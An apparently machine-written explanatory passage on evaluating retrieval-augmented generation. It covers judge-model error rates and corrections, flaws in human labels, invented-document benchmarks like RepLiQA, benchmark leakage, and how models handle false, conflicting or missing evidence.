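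| Judge | Supported responses accepted | Unsupported responses rejected | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Decider (decision model) | 96.8% | 68.5% | 82.7% | $0.09 |
| Jev (decision model) | 85.6% | 79.4% | 82.5% | $0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol (general-purpose model) | 71.2% | 94.1% | 82.7% | $10.97 |

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were half a point apart in balanced accuracy, but Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra accepted 28. In Hobbs and Hinson's system, which contains two decision models and one general-purpose model, the general-purpose model was also the strictest when used alone.

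Some of this difference comes from settings. The decision models accept a claim when they give it a probability of at least about 50%, and a user can make the judge stricter by raising that threshold. A company that blocks unsupported claims before customers see them would probably want high specificity, even if the judge then rejected many good answers. A researcher comparing models cares more that the judge makes the same errors on every model's answers.

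Long summaries with one wrong detail are hard for most judges. In the part of LLM-AggreFact drawn from CNN news summaries, one of Hobbs and Hinson's decision models caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries when it checked each one whole. Their full system, which checks the parts separately, caught 33. Hobbs and Hinson examined 15 summaries that only the full system had judged correctly, and in eight of them the gain came from checking one sentence at a time. These results give a practical reason to split answers into claims before judging them.

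### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Across all of LLM-AggreFact, that same decision model had a sensitivity of 89.1% and a specificity of 66.6%. Suppose a judge with those rates checks 1,000 claims, 950 of which the sources support. It would accept about 846 of the supported claims and 17 of the unsupported ones, so the reported support score would be 86.3% instead of the true 95%. About three in four of the claims it rejected would be supported.

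If the two rates are known, we can work backwards. The observed rate of acceptance combines correct acceptances with mistaken ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.863 + 0.666 − 1) / (0.891 + 0.666 − 1), or 0.95. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges.

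The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the other numbers, so the correction works worst for the least accurate judges.

Cheng and colleagues don't apply this correction to FACTS, but their published rates are enough to try it. A FACTS score is the average of two judges' scores, so we can use the judges' average sensitivity (78.0%) and specificity (58.1%). A model whose answers were all grounded would then score about 78%, because the judges would wrongly reject the rest, and a model with no grounded answers would still score about 42%. That range is only 36 points wide, so a one-point difference on the leaderboard would correspond to a difference of almost three points in the true share of grounded answers.

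| Model | Published score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 22% |
| o3 | 36.2% | −16% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | −35% |

The negative numbers are impossible, so at least one assumption behind the correction must be wrong. The published scores also count evasive answers as failures, whereas the judges' error rates come from the grounding check alone. Counting evasive answers as failures lowers some scores, although only by a few points in the first version of FACTS. The specificity figures rest on just 68 answers, so each could easily be off by 11 or 12 points.

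The judges' error rates probably also vary with the model that wrote the answers. An answer with six invented claims is easier to catch than an answer with one, so specificity should be higher for models that invent a lot. Longer answers give a judge more chances to reject something that the document does support. The error rates from the 320 answers therefore may not hold for every model on the leaderboard. The corrected figures in the table aren't necessarily better estimates, but they show how much a FACTS score could depend on the judges.

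*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting different models' scores with the same judge error rates can be badly misleading. The test used exam questions with known answers, so it measured correctness rather than grounding. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the judge model, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's (*J* of 0.09 against 0.38), and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points.

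Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler got a better result from a method that starts with a hand-labelled sample of each model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine the average. This method put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report sensitivity, specificity and *J* for every model they compare, and make weaker claims when *J* is low or differs between models.

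The correction is also useless when a judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-service agents that carry out transactions, describes a batch in which a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns reported no failures. A report of zero failures from such a judge is weak evidence that there were none, and only human checks can show how many it missed.

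### Are human labels a sound standard?

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but the people who label these datasets also misread documents, get tired and disagree about what counts as support.

Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels by having four large models judge all 1,749 of their examples. Where a model disagreed with the human label and gave sound reasons, two of the researchers reviewed the case. Of the 344 cases they reviewed, they concluded that the label was wrong in 117 (6.7% of the whole set), the example was ambiguous in 159 (9.1%), and the model was wrong in the other 68. One ambiguous case depended on whether a reader knows that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. The two reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the cases before a further round of review, although these were the most disputed examples.

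After these corrections, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of the nine judges, and o1 rose to second. The method can only find errors that at least one model noticed, so the labels may contain more. It may also favour judges that reason like the four models that found the errors. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but this doesn't fully remove the problem.

The labels on the CNN summaries changed the most, with the number of unsupported examples in that sample falling from 47 to 21. The GauntletScore result above depends on 57 summaries labelled as unsupported in the same dataset. If a similar share of those labels is wrong, some of the errors the system appeared to catch are false alarms.

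*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on how well citations supported answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. The possible labels included partial support, which was involved in most disagreements. GPT-4o and the humans chose the same label 56% of the time when the humans worked from scratch. Agreement rose to 72% when the humans edited the model's labels, perhaps partly because they had seen its verdict first. Another person, who rechecked disputed cases without seeing that verdict first, agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge.

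### Averaging Bias

*Averaging Bias* tests whether human annotators apply the all-or-nothing rule when they give a summary a single overall label. A summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence scores 0 under this rule, while the average of its sentence scores is 0.67. If annotators follow the rule, their labels should match the all-or-nothing score more closely than they match the average.

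Five small and medium-sized open models judged each sentence in four benchmarks of summaries and other generated text. The researchers then measured how strongly the average of the sentence verdicts and a strict score each correlated with human labels. On two of the benchmarks, the average correlated more strongly for all five judges. With the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, the correlation on the HaluEval benchmark was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the strict score. On the other two benchmarks, the average correlated more strongly for three of the five judges.

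Judge errors could produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm fails a whole summary under the strict rule. To check this, the researchers labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries themselves. The judges disagreed with these labels on 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the judge and benchmark. According to the paper's mathematical model, if annotators had followed the strict rule, errors at these rates would have been too rare to explain the result.

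The most direct evidence comes from summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges rejected at least one sentence. These made up 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful on the four benchmarks. The researchers reviewed up to 25 of them per benchmark and agreed that 61 of the 78 rejected sentences were unsupported.

The 40% figure is the least secure. It comes from a benchmark of mixed texts that the software often split into fragments, and the reviewers could not clearly label 54% of the sentences they sampled from it. On HaluEval, some unsupported sentences were stray website text in the original news summaries, so they reveal little about how annotators judge. The reviewers also wrote the paper, although they did not see the judges' verdicts while labelling. Still, the review gives good reason to think annotators miss or forgive some local errors.

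By contrast, when Seo and colleagues corrected labeling errors, they changed more labels from unsupported to supported than the reverse. The two results are compatible because *Averaging Bias* reviewed only summaries that people had accepted, so it could not find any that they had wrongly rejected. Human labels can be too lenient about long texts and too strict about individual claims.

Errors in human labels can make a judge look less accurate than it is. Of the 320 labelled FACTS answers, GPT-5 rejected 69 that people had marked as grounded. If the labellers sometimes overlooked a single unsupported claim, some of those rejections were correct. A judge that perfectly applied the all-or-nothing rule, under which one unsupported claim makes the whole answer ungrounded, would score poorly against such labels. Having people label each claim separately, then combining those labels by rule, would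 avoid much of this problem.

### Using a control to find false alarms

An evaluator can sometimes build cases whose correct label is certain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) did this in *Teaching Nemotron Greek* while preparing 40,000 examples to train a model to answer Greek questions from supplied passages. In about a fifth of the examples, the right response was to decline, because the passages did not contain the answer. A judge model marked 20.4% of these correct refusals as mistakes.

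To check the 20.4% figure, Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran the same judge on examples from which they had removed the passage with the answer. With the answer gone, every refusal was correct, but the judge marked 23.5% of them as mistakes. The 20.4% was therefore mostly false alarms, and they put the real error rate at no more than about 5%.

The control needed no human labelling, and without it the researchers might have thrown away more than a thousand good examples. But it measures only false alarms. A judge that often flags correct refusals might also miss many incorrect ones, and a low count of real errors is convincing only if the judge can find them. Adding some refusals to questions that the passages clearly answer would test whether it can.

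### Judges that favour their own family

A judge model may give higher marks to its own answers or those of related models. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research on this bias as their reason for using judges from two companies, but they don't measure how large it is in FACTS.

Averaging two judges' scores reduces the bias without removing it. Suppose a Google judge and an OpenAI judge each add four points to the scores of their own company's models. After averaging, Google's and OpenAI's models would each gain two points, and Anthropic's would gain none. The comparison between Google and OpenAI would be fair, but Anthropic's models would be at a disadvantage to both.

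The bias can also enter through the test questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a Qwen model to write the questions and reference answers for their Greek benchmark, and a model from the same family to judge the answers. They acknowledge the problem and say they did not measure its effect. They expect it to matter most for the correctness score, because the judge checks answers against material from that benchmark. The grounding score should be less affected because the judge compares the answer with the supplied passages.

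*Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) selected three judges from different model families, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.7, partly to limit shared bias. Their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.96, where 1 means perfect agreement. But the paper also selected them because their scores were close to the consensus of a larger group of judges. High agreement was therefore likely from the start, and it doesn't rule out mistakes that all three judges share.

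A panel of cheap judges can be nearly as accurate as one expensive judge. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a panel of ten small open models that Onofri and Di Pietro built in 2026. Across eight benchmarks, RAIM's balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points below that of a leading large model, at roughly 1/64 of the price.

How a panel combines its verdicts affects which errors it makes. In Hobbs and Hinson's system, evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree on it. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the system's balanced accuracy was 80.0%, not significantly different from the 79.6% of its general-purpose model alone. Compared with that model, the system accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. A panel that rejected a claim whenever any member objected would catch more unsupported claims, but it would also reject more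 supported ones.

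## How do tests with invented or closed evidence separate reading from memory?

Even a judge that made no mistakes could not tell whether a model got its answer from the supplied text or already knew it, as with the capital of Germany, because the judge only compares the answer with the text. A correct answer about a real document is therefore weak evidence that the model can find answers in a text it is given, which is what a company needs if it wants answers from its own private files.

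This memory confound gets worse as models learn more. The questions in MuSiQue (2021) were meant to be unanswerable without the supplied text, but Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthWorlds* that Llama 3.3 70B now scores over 26% on them without it. Web search tests have the same problem. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models without search tools on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. One model still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four tries.

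Invented documents mostly prevent a model from answering from memory. If a model correctly gives the length of the fictional Velmar Bridge, it either read the passage or guessed, and a correct guess is very unlikely.

With a closed evidence set, the evaluator knows which passages support an answer, but the model may still answer from memory if the documents are real. For example, the questions in LiveRAG, a 2025 competition for RAG systems, came from a fixed sample of FineWeb, a collection of web pages that developers use to train models. To separate reading from memory and also check the evidence, an evaluator needs a closed set of documents that are new to the model.

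### RepLiQA

*RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) is a large test of this kind, with 17,954 invented documents and 89,770 questions. A data company hired for the project had 80 to 90 writers in India produce articles of about 1,000 words on 17 topics, such as company policies, regional cooking and cybersecurity news. They used random name generators and searched online to check that the names did not belong to real people or organisations. One article describes a ransomware attack on "Greenfield University" in October 2023.

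A second group of workers wrote five questions about each document after reading only an automatic summary. A third group read the whole document, wrote the answers and copied out the paragraph containing each one. About 20% of the questions had no answer in the document, and the workers marked these as unanswerable so that evaluators could test whether models decline them.

Monteiro and colleagues released the documents in five parts, the first in June 2024 and the others every two months from December 2024 to June 2025. This let evaluators test a model on a part released after its training ended.

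For comparison, they used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting Wikipedia articles. As a control, they ran six of their 18 models a second time without documents to measure how much a model can get right from memory and guesswork alone. The scores below are recall, the percentage of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer.

| Model | TriviaQA, no document | TriviaQA, with document | RepLiQA, no document | RepLiQA, with document |
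|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 86.8 | 8.6 | 60.9 |
| Mistral Large | 88.1 | 86.8 | 26.5 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.4 | 87.0 | 16.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.9 | 81.0 | 34.7 | 59.0 |
| Mistral Small | 80.9 | 84.3 | 23.2 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0 | 71.0 | 19.4 | 54.8 |

On TriviaQA, three of the six models did slightly worse with the document than without it, so a high score there is almost no evidence that a model read the document. On RepLiQA, the document raised every model's score by at least 24 points.

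Recall rises with any word that matches the reference answer and does not fall when a model adds extra words, which is why the no-document scores on RepLiQA look high for invented facts. Without the document, GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall was 34.7%, but its answers matched the reference exactly only 0.02% of the time.

Monteiro and colleagues conclude that models tend to rely more on memory than on the supplied documents, partly because all the models did worse on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA. That comparison is weak evidence because the two sets ask different questions about different texts. Their answers also differ in length. TriviaQA answers are usually a name or a few words, while many RepLiQA answers are full sentences, so a correct paraphrase can lose points. The no-document control is more convincing because it changes only whether the model sees the document.

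These results are dated, and newer tests measure something slightly different. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) gave nine search systems 130 of RepLiQA's original questions and a collection of 275 documents. Six were agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and three were simpler search programs. On 118 of the questions (91%), all nine systems cited the right document in every run.

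Sharma and colleagues scored the evidence the systems cited, not their final answers, so these figures can't be compared with the 2024 ones. Sharma's figures do suggest that finding the right document in RepLiQA is now too easy to separate good systems from weaker ones. Leakage can't be the main reason, because a plain keyword search, which has no memory of training data, found 99% of the right documents.

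### The same document with different names

A fairer comparison uses the same document and question and changes only the names and numbers. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) did this with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles. They wrote 12 questions for each article and made ten versions of it with invented people, places, dates and quantities. They used rules to keep each version consistent. For example, if an article mentions fourteen casualties, the invented numbers of injured and dead must add up to the invented total.

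All nine models tested did worse on the invented versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. The models were seldom just reciting the real facts. When they got a reasoning question wrong in an invented version, their answer matched the original article's answer only 1% to 3% of the time. Familiar names seem to help in some less direct way, which the study doesn't identify.

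Gu and colleagues used the same basic idea but got a different result. They generated two matching collections of more than 6,000 documents from a database of facts, one with real names and one with invented names. In the second, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Without documents, models scored about 20% with the real names and almost zero with the invented ones. Given the right documents mixed with irrelevant ones, they did as well with invented names as with real ones, or better.

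The source of the text may explain the difference. Tighidet and colleagues started from Wikipedia articles that the models had probably seen in training, so the original versions had familiar wording as well as familiar names. In Gu and colleagues' test, a model wrote the documents for both collections, so neither had the advantage of familiar wording.

Invented names also made searching harder, so a system that had to find the documents itself retrieved fewer of the right ones from the invented collection. A low score on an invented collection can therefore come from poor search as well as poor reading. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) separates the two by asking each question three times: with no documents, with the right documents and with whatever a search returns.

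### Generating questions from a fixed collection

RepLiQA needed well over a hundred workers. Most evaluators now have a model write the questions from documents they already have.

*Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that aims to make such questions varied. The evaluator describes the expected users and types of question in ordinary language, and says how common each should be. For a health service, the users might be patients, doctors and public health authorities. For each test item, the tool picks a random document and a combination of these descriptions, and asks a model for three candidate questions with answers. It discards any that break the instructions or whose answers are not faithful to the document, and keeps one of the rest.

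The LiveRAG organisers used DataMorgana to write their test. According to *LiveRAG* (2025), the published version has 895 questions, each with one or two supporting documents and a list of the claims a good answer should make. Some questions, such as those that ask for a comparison, need two documents.

The document used to write a question may not be the only one that answers it. In a large collection, a system could lose points for citing another good source. For an unanswerable question, somebody has to show that no document contains the answer. Filice and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee in a large collection, so they left such questions out of their comparison of tools.

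CoverSynth, which Sharma and colleagues built at Scale AI, adds more checks:

1. A model labels the concepts in each passage, and software groups related passages.
2. A planning step decides which passages could support a question, including questions that need several passages or a chain of them.
3. A model writes a question in the style of a likely user and copies the supporting words from the passages.
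4. A program confirms that every quotation appears word for word in its source.
5. Other model checks test whether the question sounds realistic, whether the quotations are enough to answer it, and whether it gives away its own answer. If a question still fails after two repairs, the system discards it.

CoverSynth makes an unanswerable question by changing one thing in a question that has already passed. One model confirms that the new question has the intended flaw, and another tries to answer it from the collection. The question stays in the test only if the second model fails to answer it.

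The evaluator also needs distractors, which are documents that do not contain the answer. Random ones are easy to add. One test in *Citation Failure* (2025), for example, mixed in 19 random paragraphs from other questions. A model can often dismiss these by topic alone, so a harder test uses passages that closely resemble the one with the answer.

### Checking the labels

An exact quotation can still be the wrong evidence. To test their labels, Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 only the passages marked as evidence and checked whether it could answer the question. It could answer 91% of the generated RepLiQA questions but only 72% of those about IBM technical support. Labels made by people were no better, as Claude could answer 61% of the original human-written questions about IBM support. Some of these failures may be Claude's own mistakes, but a system that finds exactly the marked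 evidence could still be unable to answer many of the questions.

Human review can catch many bad items before the test runs. Tighidet and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft their questions and answers, and 15 people then checked them. Almost half of the drafts needed changes, and the whole annotation took about 200 hours. Filice and colleagues checked the wording and relevance of about 200 DataMorgana questions by hand and found close to perfect results, but they left a proper study of the answers for later. A fluent question can have a wrong reference answer, so evaluators need to check both.

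### A right answer from the wrong client's file

One of the collections that Sharma and colleagues used contains legal documents organised by client, with nearly identical material in different clients' files. If two clients' contracts both require 30 days' notice, an assistant that opens the wrong contract will still answer "30 days". A test that scores only the answer will count this as a success, although the same mistake could produce a wrong answer when the contracts differ.

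To measure this risk, Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three passages that shared many words with the right evidence but were not part of it. Of the legal questions the model could answer from the right evidence, it also answered 32% correctly from these passages. For questions about US federal regulations, the figure was 1%.

The agents also often cited the wrong files. On the legal questions, an agent using Opus 5 averaged 46% precision in the files it cited, compared with 99% on the regulations. Some of the unmarked files may have contained useful evidence, so 46% probably understates its precision. Even so, a test on records like these should score both the answer and which client's file it came from. An evaluator who invents the records can also give each client a different notice period, so that opening the wrong file produces a wrong answer.

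### How far the design rules out memory

If a model can answer almost no questions without the documents but most questions with them, the documents must have supplied the missing information. This comparison is the main strength of the design, and it doesn't require access to the model's training data. It shows that the answers came from the supplied text as a whole, but not which passage the model used when several contain the same fact.

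Models can guess invented facts that resemble real ones. One RepLiQA question asks what the Banshee is an omen of in countryside folklore. The answer is death, as in real Irish folklore, and GPT-3.5 got it right without the document. Another asks what a fictional Dr. Moreno said about lack of sleep. GPT-3.5 correctly guessed that it raises the risk of depression and anxiety, because a real doctor would probably say the same.

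Multiple-choice questions make guessing easier. In *FictionalQA* (2025), larger models did better than chance on questions about fictional documents before training on any of the documents.

Tighidet and colleagues checked Wikipedia and the web to make sure their invented names did not already exist. That check wouldn't have caught the sleep question, where the name is invented but the finding is ordinary medical knowledge. The no-document control catches such questions if the model tries to answer. GPT-4o's low score on RepLiQA without documents may partly reflect refusals, since the instructions told models to decline if they didn't know. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) instead told six leading models to guess even when unsure. It then sorted the correct guesses into answers to yes-or-no questions, answers to other two-way choices, and facts the models had probably memorised.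 Pure chance would give about 3% correct on that test.

An evaluator can drop every question that a model guesses correctly without documents, or report the no-document score next to the main one. Subtracting one score from the other is less reliable, because documents can also lead a model away from an answer it remembers correctly. *LiveBrowseComp* let six models search but removed every document that supported the right answer. Their average score was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search.

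### Questions that are too easy to match

A question that repeats the document's wording lets a system find the answer by matching words. RepLiQA's question writers were told to include specific names and details so that each question pointed to one document. This makes the questions clear but also easy for keyword search.

DataMorgana lets evaluators request questions worded differently from the source document. If a document gives the Amazon's "average discharge", the easy question uses that phrase, while the harder one asks how much water runs through the river. CoverSynth sends a question back for rewriting when more than half of its words overlap with the passage, and it also uses a model to check for distinctive phrases copied from the source.

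A simple check is to run a keyword search with the finished questions. The search found 99% of the right documents for RepLiQA's human-written questions, compared with 71% for CoverSynth's questions on the same collection. Part of that drop is because 72 of the 100 answerable CoverSynth questions needed more than one document.

### Text that models wrote

Model-written text may be easier for models to read than human writing, because it tends to be orderly and predictable. Evidence on whether model-written questions are also easier is mixed. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025), models scored slightly higher on model-written multiple-choice questions than on human-written ones. They answered without the documents, so the result doesn't show whether model-written text is easier to read. CoverSynth's questions,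 also written by a model, were much harder for search systems than RepLiQA's human-written ones.

Hiring people to write the documents doesn't guarantee that they will do so without a language model. The company behind RepLiQA said its writers had not used language models, but 25 of the documents end with notes such as "No conclusion provided as requested." The company reported no such instruction to its writers. Another 130 documents contain unfilled placeholders such as "Your Company". A chatbot probably wrote at least some of this text. Monteiro and colleagues also ran software that tries to detect model-written text, but the results were inconclusive.

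Searching for leftover instructions and placeholders is an easy first check, though it misses text that somebody cleaned up. An evaluator could test whether the style affects scores by having people rewrite a sample of the documents with the same facts, then comparing results on the two versions.

### Leakage after publication

Once a model has trained on an invented fact, it can answer from memory instead of reading the source. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked whether four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, had memorized public tests. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong,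 its average score over 20 benchmark entries fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

No more than 0.3% of TriviaQA leaked by this measure, yet models can answer most of its questions without the articles. The facts are widely available on the web, so models can learn them without having seen the test. A search for copied test items therefore misses many questions that models can answer from memory, which a control without documents would identify.

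Monteiro and colleagues planned for leakage with a simple formula:

leakage gap = score on the first part of RepLiQA − score on the latest part

The parts are alike in content, so a model that has seen only the first should do better on that part than on the others. But all five parts have been public since June 2025, so a newer model could have trained on all of them and show no gap. The no-document control would still work, since a model that has memorised the invented documents should answer questions about them without the text.

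Writing new material is a more lasting solution. Tighidet and colleagues can fill their templates with new names and numbers, and Gu and colleagues can generate new collections automatically. *LiveBrowseComp* instead uses real facts that were less than 90 days old when the researchers wrote the questions. Every model tested scored below 2% without search, although later models will presumably learn some of these facts.

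Agents that can search the web may also find a test while taking it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between search results that reveal a benchmark's name or question numbers, pages that contain the question or its original source, and pages that give the answer itself. Fresh documents don't prevent this once somebody posts them online, so the evaluator also has to restrict the agent's searches to the closed collection.

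## What do models do when the source is wrong, contradictory or silent?

In most of the tests above, the supplied documents contain a correct answer and the model has to find it. In real collections, a report may contain an error, two files may disagree, or nothing may cover the question. Evaluators imitate these problems by changing the evidence, which lets them decide in advance what a good response would be.

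### Replacing a true fact with a false one

In an altered-fact test, the evaluator takes a fact that models probably learned in training, puts a false version of it in a passage, and tells the model to answer from the passage. The passage then contradicts the model's memory, unlike the invented documents in RepLiQA, which the model has no memory of.

The benchmark *ClashEval* (2024) studies conflicts between a model's memory and outside evidence. *FaithEval* (Ming and colleagues, 2024), another benchmark, has about 4,900 examples in three tasks. The passage contains a false statement in the first task, supports conflicting answers in the second, and lacks the answer in the third.

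FaithEval's title mentions a moon made of marshmallows. If a passage says this and the user asks what the moon is made of, "marshmallows" passes and "rock" fails. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes FaithEval, also counts an answer as correct only if it follows the false premise. A model can score high on this task only by repeating falsehoods from the text, so a high score is evidence that it sticks to its source.

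Models often fail to do so. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of tests for unsupported statements, reports that they tend to fall back on common knowledge when a passage contradicts it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, found the same in newer models. They gave 39 open models 791 questions, once with a true passage and once with an altered one, and told them to answer only from the passage. These are some of the results:

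| Model | Correct, true passage | Gave the false answer, altered passage | Declined, altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, with reasoning | 90% | 54% | 4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, without reasoning | 88% | 47% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 42% | 13% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 83% | 41% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 35% | 14% |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 27% | 24% |

All 39 models did worse on the altered passages than on the true ones, and none gave the expected false answer more than 55% of the time. Poor reading can't explain most of the drop, because the models did well on the true passages. The scoring groups real-world answers with other mistakes, so it doesn't show how often a model answered from memory. Some failures may also come from flaws in the test, since an altered passage can contradict itself if the editing leaves a trace of the original fact.

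The drop is much larger than the one Tighidet and colleagues found with invented names, which was at most 5.3 points. The two studies used different models and questions, but the gap suggests that models have much less trouble with unfamiliar facts than with facts that contradict what they learned. A good score on invented documents may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model will handle such contradictions.

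### Should a model repeat a false statement?

One view is that the model should report what the document says and let the reader judge whether it is true. This suits questions about the document itself, such as what a contract requires or what happens in a novel. It also suits documents newer than the model's training data. If a company has since changed its chief executive, an up-to-date memo will conflict with the name the model learned.

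The other view is that the model should report what the document says and add a warning if the content seems wrong. This suits users who will act on the answer. A nurse who asks about the dose in a leaflet needs to know both what the leaflet says and that the figure is ten times the usual dose.

I'd-rather-have-it-checked cases like the nurse's expose a gap in the scoring.

According to *HalluLens*, FaithEval accepts any response that contains the expected answer, so "The passage says marshmallows, but the moon is really made of rock" would score the same as "marshmallows". The first response would fail under an all-or-nothing grounding rule like the one in FACTS, because the passage doesn't support the claim about rock.

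An evaluator who wants warnings has to score them separately from the model's account of the document. The test also needs some true but surprising documents, such as the memo about the new chief executive. Otherwise a model could score well by objecting to everything unfamiliar.

Some training pushes models towards following the text. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 1,600 ordinary reading questions. One version earned a reward for matching the reference answer. Another earned an additional reward when the model, acting as its own judge, found that the passage supported the answer "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". They then tested both on 300 of FaithEval's altered-fact questions:

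| Training | Altered-fact questions | Ordinary reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 32.8% |
| Reward for matching the reference answer | 61.8% | 62.1% |
| Both rewards | 70.4% | 57.0% |

Most of the gain came from ordinary training on answering from passages. The extra reward added 8.6 points but lowered accuracy on the ordinary questions, mainly on one set that requires calculation. Training like this should make a model better at reporting what a text says, but it could also make the model more likely to repeat a false web page, like the hot-dog ranking, without comment.

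### When two sources disagree

If two documents give different answers, an evaluator can reward the model for choosing the right answer, for reporting the conflict, or for giving more weight to the better source. FaithEval rewards only reporting the conflict. In an example from *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, two documents give different names for the same character, and a model that picks either name fails.

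This rule makes sense when nothing in the documents favours one side. *Thomson* uses this task and the missing-answer task, but not the altered-fact task. It relates the two it uses to legal work, where case files may be incomplete or contradictory. The test still needs comparable documents that agree, because otherwise a model that always reported a conflict would get a perfect score.

Sources often differ in reliability. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether 13 models take this into account, using 500 fictional worlds. Suppose one source reports that a parcel is in depot A, and another reports that it is in depot B. In one version of the world, later checks confirmed seven of the first source's eight earlier reports but only four of the second's. The other version swaps these records and changes nothing else.

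In separate requests, the researchers asked which source had the better record and which location the model supported. They measured the influence of the records as follows:

swap effect = share choosing B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source has the better record

A swap effect of 100 points means the model always sided with the better record, and 0 means swapping the records made no overall difference. The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled worlds. Its last column shows how much choices differed between reports that came from separate observations and reports that repeated the same one.

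| Model | Identified the better record | Swap effect | Effect of separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

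All six models could almost always tell which source had the better record, but they differed greatly in how much they relied on that record. Asking a model which source is more reliable is therefore a poor way to predict which one it will follow. Some choices also depended on features that should not matter, such as the order of the reports, which moved Qwen3.5 27B's choices by 43.7 points.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu set no correct answer for these unresolved conflicts. But a simple calculation suggests that a large swap effect is reasonable. Suppose the two locations are equally likely at first, the sources err independently, and their past records give their true reliability. If the source with the 7/8 record reports A and the source with the 4/8 record reports B, then:

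probability of A = (7/8 × 1/2) / (7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2) = 7/8

Someone who has to choose should pick A, or B if the records are swapped. A model that ignores the records gives up useful evidence. However, the measure counts only choices between the two locations, so it doesn't show whether a model would tell a user about the conflict.

The wording of the prompt can change how much the records affect a model's answers. For Qwen3.5 27B, restating the relevant facts raised the swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the facts by source made little further difference, but adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. The same changes barely affected how the smaller Qwen3.5 9B used the records. All three models in this experiment still answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled the matter.

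### Removing the answer

When the supplied sources don't contain the answer, the grounded response is to abstain. *Thomson* describes a FaithEval example in which the passage gives the number of people who drove alone in 2009 but has carpooling figures only from 2015. A model asked which group was larger in 2009 should reply that the answer is unknown.

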